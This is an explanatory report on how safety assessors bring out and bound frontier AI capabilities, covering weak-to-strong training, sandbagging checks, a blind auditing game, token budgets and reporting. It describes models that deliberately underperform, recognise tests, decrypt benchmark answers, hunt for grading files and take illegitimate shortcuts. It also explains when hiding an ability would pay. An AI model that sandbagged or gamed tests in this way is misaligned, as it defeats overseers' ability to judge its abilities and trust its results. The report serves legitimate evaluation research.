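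The difficulty may come later than the argument implies, because people can spend much longer on an example than the model does. Redwood Research notes that someone could take a week to construct or evaluate an action that a model produces in five minutes. Some scoring also needs no expertise, because a program can check whether a break-in worked or a formal proof is valid. Scoring becomes difficult much sooner in biology, where checking an answer can take weeks.

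### Training with weak labels or none

A strong model can also learn from a weaker teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the original 2023 result, in which a GPT-4-level model trained only on the answers of a GPT-2-level model did much better than its teacher. Proposed explanations include the stronger model's greater capacity and stopping training before the model learns the teacher's mistakes.

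Researchers measure success as the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (s − s_weak)/(s_strong − s_weak),

where s is the strong model's score after learning from the weak teacher, s_weak is the teacher's score, and s_strong is what the strong model would score if trained on correct answers. A PGR of 1 means that the weak teacher was as useful as correct answers.

Recent methods have come close to a PGR of 1. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a 0.5-billion-parameter model teach a 4-billion-parameter one to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods by hand and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

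The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a service that scored them against correct answers. The training used only weak labels, but the search for a training method used correct answers, which would not exist for a task too hard for the experts. When the researchers applied one of the agents' better ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production system, it added half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they had not drawn out the model's own judgements well enough.

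*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that training on a filtered set of a weaker model's answers worked as well as training on correct answers, and sometimes better, in general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. The filter uses the weaker model's internal activity to predict which of its answers are right. Building the filter presumably requires some questions with known answers, so this method too may be harder to use where experts don't know the answers. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) recovered a strongly locked coding ability in a 14-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on filtered solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model, after reinforcement learning had failed.

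Other methods use no outside answers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label its own training examples. Their algorithm looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. Fine-tuning the model on those labels worked as well as training it on the correct labels in tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness.

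One task the model does better than people is guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators averaged 60% accuracy, while the model reached 80% after training on its own labels, the same as after training on correct labels. Training on the human labels did not bring out the model's full ability. For this task, elicitation did not require accurate human annotators.

The method may work better on stronger models. On the truthfulness test, it did somewhat worse than correct labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and about as well with a 70-billion-parameter one. This result covers only one test and two model sizes, but it is evidence against the claim that elicitation must get harder as models improve.

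Most of these experiments involve judging answers, whereas a dangerous task usually requires a model to act over many steps. A trained judge could help by providing the scores for reinforcement learning. The same researchers used their method to build a judge for a version of Claude Sonnet 4, then used its scores to train an assistant. The assistant did about as well overall as one trained with human labels, but worse on mathematics and coding, which are closer to the abilities assessors worry about.

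Self-labelling can also find the wrong concept. When the researchers secretly defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on more realistic problems. Some used no labels, and others trained on easy labelled questions in the hope that the skill would carry over to hard ones. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy when the prompt for a mathematics problem mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, apparently because the agreement was more noticeable to the model than whether the solution was right.

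They also asked models to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after seeing unlabelled examples that were at least 99% safe, as they often would be in practice. The score was the chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. Only one method, training on easy questions, exceeded 0.75. The larger model again did better, with this method scoring 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter one. No method was reliable across all the problems.

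Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or learning from a weaker teacher, so their results do not rule out those methods. But they identify a problem that affects every method here, which is that an assessor may not notice that the training has failed where no correct answers exist. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the training brought out something else.

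The argument that effort grows with ability is therefore strongest for tasks whose answers nobody can check. Weak teachers and self-labelling can replace some of the expertise that assessors lack, but the evidence for this comes mainly from tasks where researchers could check the answers afterwards.

### What outside assessors can reach

Many outside assessors can't use any of these methods on the strongest models. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI says that it often lacks access to fine-tuning and may be underestimating the most that models can do, particularly for attackers. AISI also doesn't always use as much computation as it could or build a special scaffold. It can change those choices, but only the developer can grant access to fine-tuning.

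An assessor's access to a model can range from sending prompts, to seeing the probabilities the model assigns to each token, to training it and examining its internal activity. The grafting methods that opened password locks require the deepest access. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need this access because a model may detect that it is being tested without mentioning it in its written reasoning. But deep access could leak developers' trade secrets, and it takes up their engineers' time. Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by running the assessor's training on their own servers and returning only the results.

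An outside assessor who cannot fine-tune a model can say little about what the developer's own staff, or someone who stole the weights, could do with it. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, but outsiders have to wait until the developer publishes the weights, unless it shares them early.

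## Checking whether the model is holding back

Larger token budgets, better scaffolds and clearer prompts help a model that is trying to do well, but not one that knows the right answer and submits a wrong one. A model that sandbags in this way may get the same score with ten times as many tokens, and an assessor could easily conclude that it had reached the limit of its ability. The assessor therefore needs separate checks for whether a model with a low score is holding back.

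### Why a model can hide ability but not fake it

An AI system can deliberately perform below its ability but not above it, just as a chess grandmaster can choose to lose to a beginner but the beginner can't choose to win. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) builds an economic theory of AI testing on this asymmetry. Passing a hard test shows that a system has at least that much ability, but failing it sets no upper limit, because a more capable system could have failed on purpose.

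In their sandbagging example, a developer tests an AI system and then limits what it may do, such as how much money it may spend. The right action is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the circumstances. A system of ability c can take any action up to c, and its bias b makes it aim too high by that amount. A limit prevents some of the excess, but it also prevents high actions when they are right. For a developer who knows both c and b, the best limit is

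min{c, 1 − b}.

The table uses two of the bias patterns that Bergemann and colleagues considered. Bias rises with ability in one (b = 0.4c − 0.1) and falls in the other (b = 0.5 − 0.4c).

| Ability | Bias, if it rises with ability | Best limit | Bias, if it falls with ability | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

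If bias rises with ability, a system of ability 1.0 gains by sandbagging, because it gets a limit of 0.70 when it does its best and a looser limit of 0.78 when it scores like a system of ability 0.8. A developer who knows this can do no better than set the same limit for every system, at about 0.75 if all abilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, so the test doesn't affect the outcome. If bias falls with ability, the strongest system gets the loosest limit by doing its best, so the test works as well as observing ability directly.

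Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble the case where bias rises, because a high score usually brings stricter safeguards. But a model has a reason to sandbag only if it has a preference about those safeguards and knows that its score affects them. The example assumes both, so it shows when sandbagging would benefit a model but doesn't show how often sandbagging happens.

Models can get a high score without the ability the test is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, in which the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. Someone who reads such a run can see what happened, but a model that deliberately fails a test and does it well may leave no visible sign.

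*What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that if a model can make every distinction its evaluator can, it can imitate a weaker model so exactly that no evaluator who looks only at behaviour can tell the two apart. The model needs this ability only for the behaviour the evaluator examines, so it doesn't have to be more capable than the evaluator overall. Harder tasks and richer scaffolds change the model's behaviour, but they don't help the evaluator distinguish a perfect imitation from a model that is actually weaker. The proof doesn't establish how close any current model comes to perfect imitation, and it doesn't cover evaluators who examine the model's internal activity.

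### What assessors have seen so far

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from late 2025, which drew on tests of more than 30 systems, AISI said that models could sometimes strategically underperform when prompted to do so. It had no evidence that any had tried to do this spontaneously.

Bergemann and colleagues cite tests from 2024, including work by Apollo Research, in which researchers gave models information indicating that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of their knowledge. Some models then underperformed. These results show that a model can connect its score with what will happen to it and act on that connection. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary tests, where the prompts don't include consequences.

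Developers have reported little since then. Anthropic said its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. The nearest thing to a spontaneous case is still from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5, which considered underperforming on a small fraction of its biology tasks.

The lack of confirmed cases is evidence against models holding back, because monitors and assessors have now examined a large number of runs. It is weaker evidence about a model that holds back without writing down its reasons. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening. For example, models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a monitor has less to read.

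### Models increasingly recognise tests

A model that sandbags only in tests has to recognise them. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hobbhahn (2025), who heads Apollo Research, put the rate of test awareness at 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also described models searching for files with names like "grader.py" and reasoning about what the grader required.

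Later reports are consistent with this. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had shown almost no test awareness until early 2026 but came close to American models within a few months. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) summarises a similar statement from OpenAI in December.

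Counting only what models write would now miss some of this awareness. Anthropic had an investigator review the transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2's automated behavioural audits using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The 43% figure can't be compared with Hobbhahn's, which was measured differently. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

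A model's recognising that it is being tested need not change the result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent working on a long task met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a wrong one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

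A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). However, the sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured, so the result may agree with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the supposed purpose matters more. Peralice tested one environment over a few days and called the work tentative.

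These studies mostly measured whether models behave well, and a model that behaves better when watched is not hiding an ability, but the findings still matter for capability tests. A model that mistakes a hacking exercise for a test of whether it will refuse may decline or make little effort, and so score badly without intending to deceive. An assessor can reduce this risk by stating the test's purpose plainly and then checking the model's reasoning for signs that it misunderstood.

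Another remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model respond. This works well for studying ordinary behaviour but is probably less useful for finding the limit of a dangerous ability, since few real conversations contain a task hard enough to reveal it.

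### Four checks for hidden ability

An assessor can train the model on a correct demonstration of the task and see whether the score jumps. Such training often restored the hidden abilities of password-locked models.

Comparing a model's results on related tasks may reveal an odd pattern, such as repairing complicated programs but failing to find a simple security flaw. This works best when the model holds back only on certain tasks, because a model that underperforms equally on everything looks like a weaker model.

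The assessor can also give the model the same task under different descriptions and compare the scores. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses this method because nobody knows a model's true ability, so a single low score is impossible to interpret. The model receives ordinary data-analysis tasks, either alone or with a note presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability test. A lower score with the note suggests that the model tends to hold back. The test would miss a model that holds back only on genuinely dangerous tasks, or one that realises the note is fake.

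Finally, the assessor can read the model's internal activity with a probe, a simple statistical classifier. Researchers train the probe on examples of the model acting honestly and dishonestly, then check whether it detects dishonesty during the test. This requires access to the model's internals. Probes also vary between models and often fail to carry over from one kind of deception to another, according to work cited in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*.

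### A blind trial of the checks

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a blind exercise in which AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic tried these methods. A red team prepared five models and secretly trained two of them to hold back. A blue team of three or four people had to identify those two. It received the models' weights, their test results and, for comparison, a weaker model that it knew to be harmless. It had 160 person-hours to use any method except training, then another 80 when it could also train the models.

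The red team deliberately made the task hard. Both sandbagging models were versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one, so they made the mistakes of a real weak model. The team also gave some of the models strange but harmless habits. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After training was allowed |
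|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Harmless; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

At first the blue team classified only Oak correctly, and it declared that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only model fit for release. With training, it correctly identified Cedar as a sandbagger and Maple as harmless, but it lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak. The team's stated percentages are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model.

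The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts, although the model was holding back. Reading transcripts also produced false alarms. Yew was a copy of the harmless comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, but the team found its repeated mistakes suspicious because they expected a model of that apparent size to do better. Assessors who expect each new model to beat the last could make the same error.

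Changing the prompt also misled the team. They tried worked examples and 16 other prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly. Harmless models sometimes improved as much as the sandbagging ones, or more, and different models responded to different prompts. A small change to the indentation of the tool descriptions brought out Oak's hidden abilities, but few assessors would think to vary that.

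Probes did better, giving clearly raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but the team didn't consider them reliable. Double negatives triggered them in Baobab, and they didn't work at all on Oak.

Training on a single correct solution was the most effective method and raised Cedar's scores above their original level. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking exercises, but later analysis found that it raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. Supplying Oak's hidden trigger raised its score by only 13 points, so the gain from training was much larger than what the model had held back. Some harmless models also gained about ten points on a test after training. Training on a different task helped with Cedar, whose sandbagging was broad, but would not have revealed Oak's.

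The blue team had done better in an easier practice round. In 40 hours it found one of two sandbagging models by reading transcripts, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. Those models had learned to underperform from examples produced under instructions to do badly, so they made more obvious mistakes than models trained to copy a real weak model.

The exercise involved one blue team and ten models across both rounds, too few to estimate how often each check works. It was harder than a current assessment in one respect, because the red team had trained sandbagging directly into the models, so they never reasoned about it in writing. Jordan Taylor, who worked on the exercise, gave the personal view that today's models usually reveal deliberate misbehaviour in their reasoning or admit to it. Taylor also warned that assessors may be playing on "easy-mode" compared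 with what is coming.

An assessor who wants an upper bound on what people could do with the model doesn't need to know whether it was sandbagging. If training raises the score by 20 points, the assessor should use the higher score, whatever the cause. The false alarms in the exercise therefore matter less for this purpose than the results suggest. They matter more for a bound on what the model might do by itself, because deliberately hiding an ability would be a reason to distrust its behaviour elsewhere.

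### Whether routine checks are enough

Many assessors could reasonably treat sandbagging as a minor problem for now. AISI had found no spontaneous cases by late 2025, and Anthropic's later monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found none either. When models have recognised a test, they have reportedly often tried to score higher, for example by searching for grading files or decrypting the answers to BrowseComp, as one would expect from training that rewards success. On this view, an assessor should train the model on one or two demonstrations of each dangerous task, read a sample of its reasoning and put the remaining effort into scaffolds and token budgets.

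The reliability of such checks depends on how common sandbagging is. Suppose a check catches 90% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If 1 model in 100 sandbags, a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of sandbagging. If half of all models sandbag, the chance is 11%. In the first case, a pass is reassuring mainly because sandbagging was already unlikely. The check would also raise about 22 false alarms in that case for every sandbagging model it caught, and each alarm takes time to investigate.

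Checking whether a model is holding back probably takes more effort as models become more capable, though the evidence is indirect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that more capable models appear to be more aware of their situation, and that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A stronger model should also be better at imitating a weaker one. As visible reasoning becomes less informative, assessors will have to rely more on probes and training, which need deeper access to the model and more skilled work than reading a transcript.

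Of the checks, training held up best in the blind trial, but the assessor needs a correct demonstration for each kind of dangerous task, since a model may hold back on one kind and not another. Good demonstrations also become harder to produce as models overtake the experts. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but *Exploration Hacking* showed that models can be trained to resist it. Fine-tuning those models on demonstrations still recovered the hidden abilities.

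The blue team spent an average of 48 person-hours on each model and still misjudged three of the five. Routine checks take far less time, and they are a sensible minimum while no one has confirmed a case of a model holding back spontaneously. They would no longer be enough if one case were confirmed in a leading model, because assessors would have to reconsider low scores from similar models that had passed the same checks.

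## Deciding when to stop and what to report

An assessor could always do more, even after fixing failures, trying scaffolds, raising budgets and checking for sandbagging. Whatever rule they use for stopping, they assume that further work would not change the decision.

### When the score stops rising

One rule is to raise the token budget until the score levels off. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that turn limits, timeouts and poor handling of the context window can all make the score level off before the model reaches the limit of its abilities.

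If a model uses about 50,000 tokens per turn and the scaffold stops it after 100 turns, it can use only about five million tokens, so raising the token budget from five million to 50 million changes nothing. *Proof of Time* (2026), a test of how well models judge scientific ideas, allowed 15, 30 or 50 messages per attempt, and most models became much more accurate as the limit rose. An assessor who kept the limit at 15 and raised only the token budget could have missed that improvement.

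Poor memory handling has a similar effect. If the summary of a long run doesn't mention that an approach failed, the model may try it again, using more tokens without getting closer to a solution.

After a long session, starting new ones can improve results more than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave four agent systems between 100,000 and 100 million tokens and rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The best of ten independent sessions has those odds against a single session, so running ten times as many sessions adds 400 points. Every system kept improving over the whole range, but at the largest budgets a tenfold increase added fewer than 400 points, so fresh sessions would have gained more than further work in the same one.

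Chance makes a plateau harder to find. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), accuracy usually rose with longer runs and then levelled off or fell. Results on individual tasks switched between right and wrong from one budget to the next, so a single run per task could not show where the plateau began.

A curve may also flatten because the model has nearly finished the test. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, Mythos Preview's score levelled off when it was already completing most of the steps.

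Assessors should record why each run ended. If many runs hit a turn limit or timeout, they can raise only that limit and test again. Scaffolds can also make performance rise suddenly. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the performance curves for some models jumped near the end of the budget because the scaffold reminded the models to submit before they ran out of tokens.

### Finding a large enough budget

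AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the range of tasks it can solve, has stopped growing. Reach is more useful here than the average score, which can keep rising just because the model solves the same tasks more reliably. AISI also reports reach and reliability at each budget, so readers can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens.

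AISI is also developing ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, but it still lists as an open question whether this can work. The obvious method is to fit a curve to the results of the cheaper runs and extend it, but the trend may change beyond the range tested.

Other tools save computation but don't find the right token budget. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, which stops repeating a test once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. It requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because one rare success may be what the assessor most needs to see. A precise score at ten million tokens doesn't show what the model could do with 100 million, but assessors could use the saved computation to run that larger test.

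EarlyEval, developed at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with David Lo of Singapore Management University, stops a run once it can confidently predict the outcome. On three benchmarks, it used up to 44% fewer tokens and predicted outcomes with 89% to 97% accuracy. Scores changed by one or two percentage points. That error is small for a leaderboard, but it could matter a lot for an upper bound on a model's abilities if the wrongly stopped runs include rare ones that would have succeeded late.

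### Stopping on cost, failures or effort

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It should fall as the budget grows and more runs succeed, then rise as the extra tokens go to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. But the budget with the lowest cost per success doesn't show the most the model can do, and an attacker hoping to steal millions of dollars would spend well beyond it.

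METR's protocol for testing autonomy instead sets a minimum token budget of twice the cost of the human labour the task requires. For an eight-hour task at an assumed $100 an hour, that is $1,600, enough for 26 of AISI's most expensive runs.

METR (2026) also proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. For the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. A developer would have little reason to spend more on agents once people are cheaper. This reasoning is less useful for assessing weapons risks, because a terrorist may be unable to hire a virologist at any price.

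METR's guidelines let an assessor stop after addressing the five biggest causes of failure. This limits the work, but if new, fixable failures keep appearing, that suggests more work would raise the score. The guidelines also let the assessor ignore some kinds of failure if they never appeared in the development set, so a small or narrow development set makes the rule easier to satisfy.

Matching a threat actor's effort is harder than matching its total spending. AISI compares actors by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. Suppose an assessor spends $1 million on 1,000 runs, or $1,000 each. An attacker with $100,000 and a single target can spend 100 times as much on that target as the assessor spent on each run. Any match also goes out of date as tokens get cheaper.

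The basic test in METR's protocol is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. The most direct check is to ask a second team to try, but that team may fail for the same reasons as the first if it has similar training, uses the same scaffold and has no better access to the model.

### Signing off and adding a margin

In its guidelines, METR asks assessors to declare two things when they finish. The first is that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and do not expect another team to improve significantly on their test-set score. The second is that their safety margin is large enough to cover any gains from further elicitation, scaling and the passage of time.

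An assessor who has never heard of a useful technique could honestly sign both declarations. METR therefore proposes checking them later, by having another team try to improve the result and by comparing the projected performance with what agents achieve. Assessors can also test their procedure beforehand on a familiar model, or on a password-locked one whose hidden ability they know.

For a time horizon, the simplest safety margin is a multiplier. If h is the measured horizon, m the margin and H the danger threshold, the assessor treats the model as below the threshold only if

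m × h < H.

The decision changes when m reaches H/h. The assessor must base any margin for better elicitation on evidence of how much such work usually adds, and must allow separately for measurement error.

METR's protocol gives an example in which a safety argument needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold. If the 95% confidence interval includes the threshold, the assessor must either repeat all the tasks until the interval excludes it, with a correction for stopping early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeating the tasks has limited value because it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks, which is much of the uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates.

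The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. These errors matter less if the threshold comes from the same task timings, because they affect both the horizon and the threshold.

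The same multiplier can also represent different amounts of improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for models as task length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes, so a threefold margin provides less protection for a model with a five-minute horizon than for one with a two-hour horizon.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer's danger threshold is a time horizon of 8 hours. An assessor measures a model's horizon as 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, 5 hours with 10 million and 9 hours with 40 million. The horizon is still rising at the largest budget. The table shows what the assessor could report after stopping at each budget.

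| Largest budget tested | Measured horizon | Margin needed to reach 8 hours | Horizon with a margin of 2 | What the report could honestly claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 2 hours | 4 | 4 hours, below the threshold | The horizon is about 2 hours at this budget and unknown at larger ones |
| 10 million tokens | 5 hours | 1.6 | 10 hours, above the threshold | The horizon is at least about 5 hours and rose 2.5-fold when the budget quadrupled |
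| 40 million tokens | 9 hours | None | 18 hours, above the threshold | The estimate has passed the threshold, and its upper limit is unknown |

After the smallest test, the assessor could not honestly report that the model "has a two-hour horizon" without giving the token budget. Doubling the measured result to allow a margin would have led to the right decision at 10 million tokens, but not after the smallest test.

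Extending the trend would have led to the same decision. If the horizon had grown another 2.5-fold, it would have reached 12.5 hours at 40 million tokens, well above the 9 hours measured. At 160 million tokens, the horizon would be about 16 hours if it grew 1.8-fold again, or about 12 hours if growth slowed as much as it did before.

A larger margin could have corrected the smallest test's result. AISI's estimate for the strongest models rose about sevenfold between 2.5 million and 50 million tokens, and a sevenfold margin would raise a two-hour estimate to 14 hours. But it would also raise the estimate for a weaker model from 1.2 hours to 8.4, even if that model could not improve with more tokens, so the developer would restrict a harmless model. If the assessor can afford the larger test, running it is better than guessing the margin.

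Measurement error alone could change the decision. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2.2 times its central estimate. With the same relative error, the upper end for the five-hour result would be about 11 hours, so even at 10 million tokens the assessor could not be 95% confident that the model was below the threshold.

The developer might still be able to make a narrower claim. If the horizon rises smoothly between the last two measurements, it reaches eight hours at about 30 million tokens, so the developer could argue that the model stays below the threshold for users limited to 10 million tokens, after allowing for measurement error and better scaffolds. This argument depends on the limit holding in practice, but users could get round it by saving their notes and continuing in a new session, and it would not restrict anyone who stole the model.

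### Checking estimates against later results

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe two cases in which later work greatly raised published benchmark scores. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% on buffer overflows, a kind of memory attack, and 24% on more advanced memory attacks. Google's Project Naptime raised these to 100% and 76% with straightforward changes to the agent. Palisade Research spent five weeks on InterCode-CTF and raised GPT-4o's best reported score from 40% to 92%. An assessor who had relied on the original scores would have badly underestimated the models, though benchmark scores don't show how often a developer's formal upper bound fails.

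Petrov and Volkov of Palisade then used open competitions as a second team. In March 2025, Palisade and the company Hack The Box invited AI agents to compete with people on 20 hacking challenges over 48 hours, for $7,500 in prizes. Palisade had chosen the difficulty by testing its own agent, React&Plan, on similar older tasks, and expected AI to solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, while four of the seven agents solved 19, and the best of them finished 20th among 403 registered teams.

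Palisade's estimate was therefore too low even for its own agent, and other agents did better. The agents may not all have used the same model, so their set-ups may not explain the whole difference. The results also did not depend simply on effort. One team spent about 500 hours developing its scaffold and another only 17, but both solved 19 challenges. Palisade matched them using standard Claude Code with a suitable prompt. Only one challenge was left unsolved, so the competition could not show which of these agents was strongest.

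The agents' results diverged a week later in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger competition with 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. The best AI agent solved 20 challenges and finished in roughly the top tenth, while Palisade's Claude Code agent solved only five. About two-thirds of the challenges required contact with outside machines, and Palisade had not designed the agent's scaffold for that. If only Palisade's agents had entered, the best AI result would have been five challenges solved instead of 20.

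Open competitions have limits as a second team. None of the nine security startups Palisade invited accepted, though another joined uninvited. A developer can't give the public a secret model, so an open competition mostly provides a check after release. A private competition among vetted teams could happen before release, but it would bring in fewer new ideas.

METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a forecast that others could check. Its worst case, the 97.5th percentile of METR's projections, was a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR based the forecast on past growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models and the uncertainty in its latest measurement, and assumed that OpenAI might have equally capable models internally 60 days before release.

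akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, lists METR's February estimates as 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, both far below that projection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimate of 14.5 hours, which was above it. METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models, so this did not refute it, but it would have been unsafe as a bound for the whole industry.

Even that comparison is uncertain. In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had reduced recent 50% horizon estimates by up to 20%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also changed its test since the projection. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

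A later check can also fail because the test is too easy. Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this much too low. METR's suite cannot show which forecast is closer, because its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

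The model may change between the assessment and the check. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. An upper bound based only on the older version would not have covered the newer one.

### What a report must state

Batalis suggests asking what the assessors in any safety test actually measured and what claims that supports. The table lists what a reader needs to judge an upper bound and what METR provided in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

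| What the reader needs | What METR reported |
|---|---|
| The threat, models and period that the bound covers | Automated AI research and self-copying AI; OpenAI models that continue the existing trend for six months; no coverage of misuse |
| The version tested and the set-ups tried, including those that did not help | Results collected after OpenAI's warning about a bug; METR's main scaffold, a simple scaffold with compaction, and Codex, whose estimated horizon was under an hour |
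| The limits on each attempt, and scores at several budgets | 32 million tokens, with only modest gains beyond 5 million |
| The margin of error and the effect of scoring choices | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes; separate estimates with cheating counted as success and faulty tasks removed |
| The safety margin and the decision it supports | A worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, compared with 20 hours, a level METR still considered too low for catastrophic risk from these threats |
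| What the assessors took on trust, and who could change the report | Assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify; OpenAI had to approve publication |

METR's report does well on most of these points. It gives dates but not staff hours, so a reader can't easily compare METR's effort with an attacker's. One of OpenAI's assurances was that it had shared every elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. If that was wrong, METR's tests might not have revealed it.

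One result in the report also weakens its reassurance. When METR counted successful cheating as success and removed the faulty tasks, the horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval reaching 17.4 hours. That upper end is already longer than the worst case METR projected for five months later, and not far below 20 hours. METR had good reasons to count cheating as failure, but readers can see how much the conclusion depends on that choice only because METR published both results.

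Recent system cards show other ways to help the reader. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess each danger level from "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which results mattered most to the decision. In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Three weeks later, it put Claude Opus 5.5 below the same threshold, partly because the model had not improved on several of Mythos 5.1's disqualifying weaknesses. A specific reason like this is easier to challenge than a total score because another team can test whether better elicitation removes the weakness.

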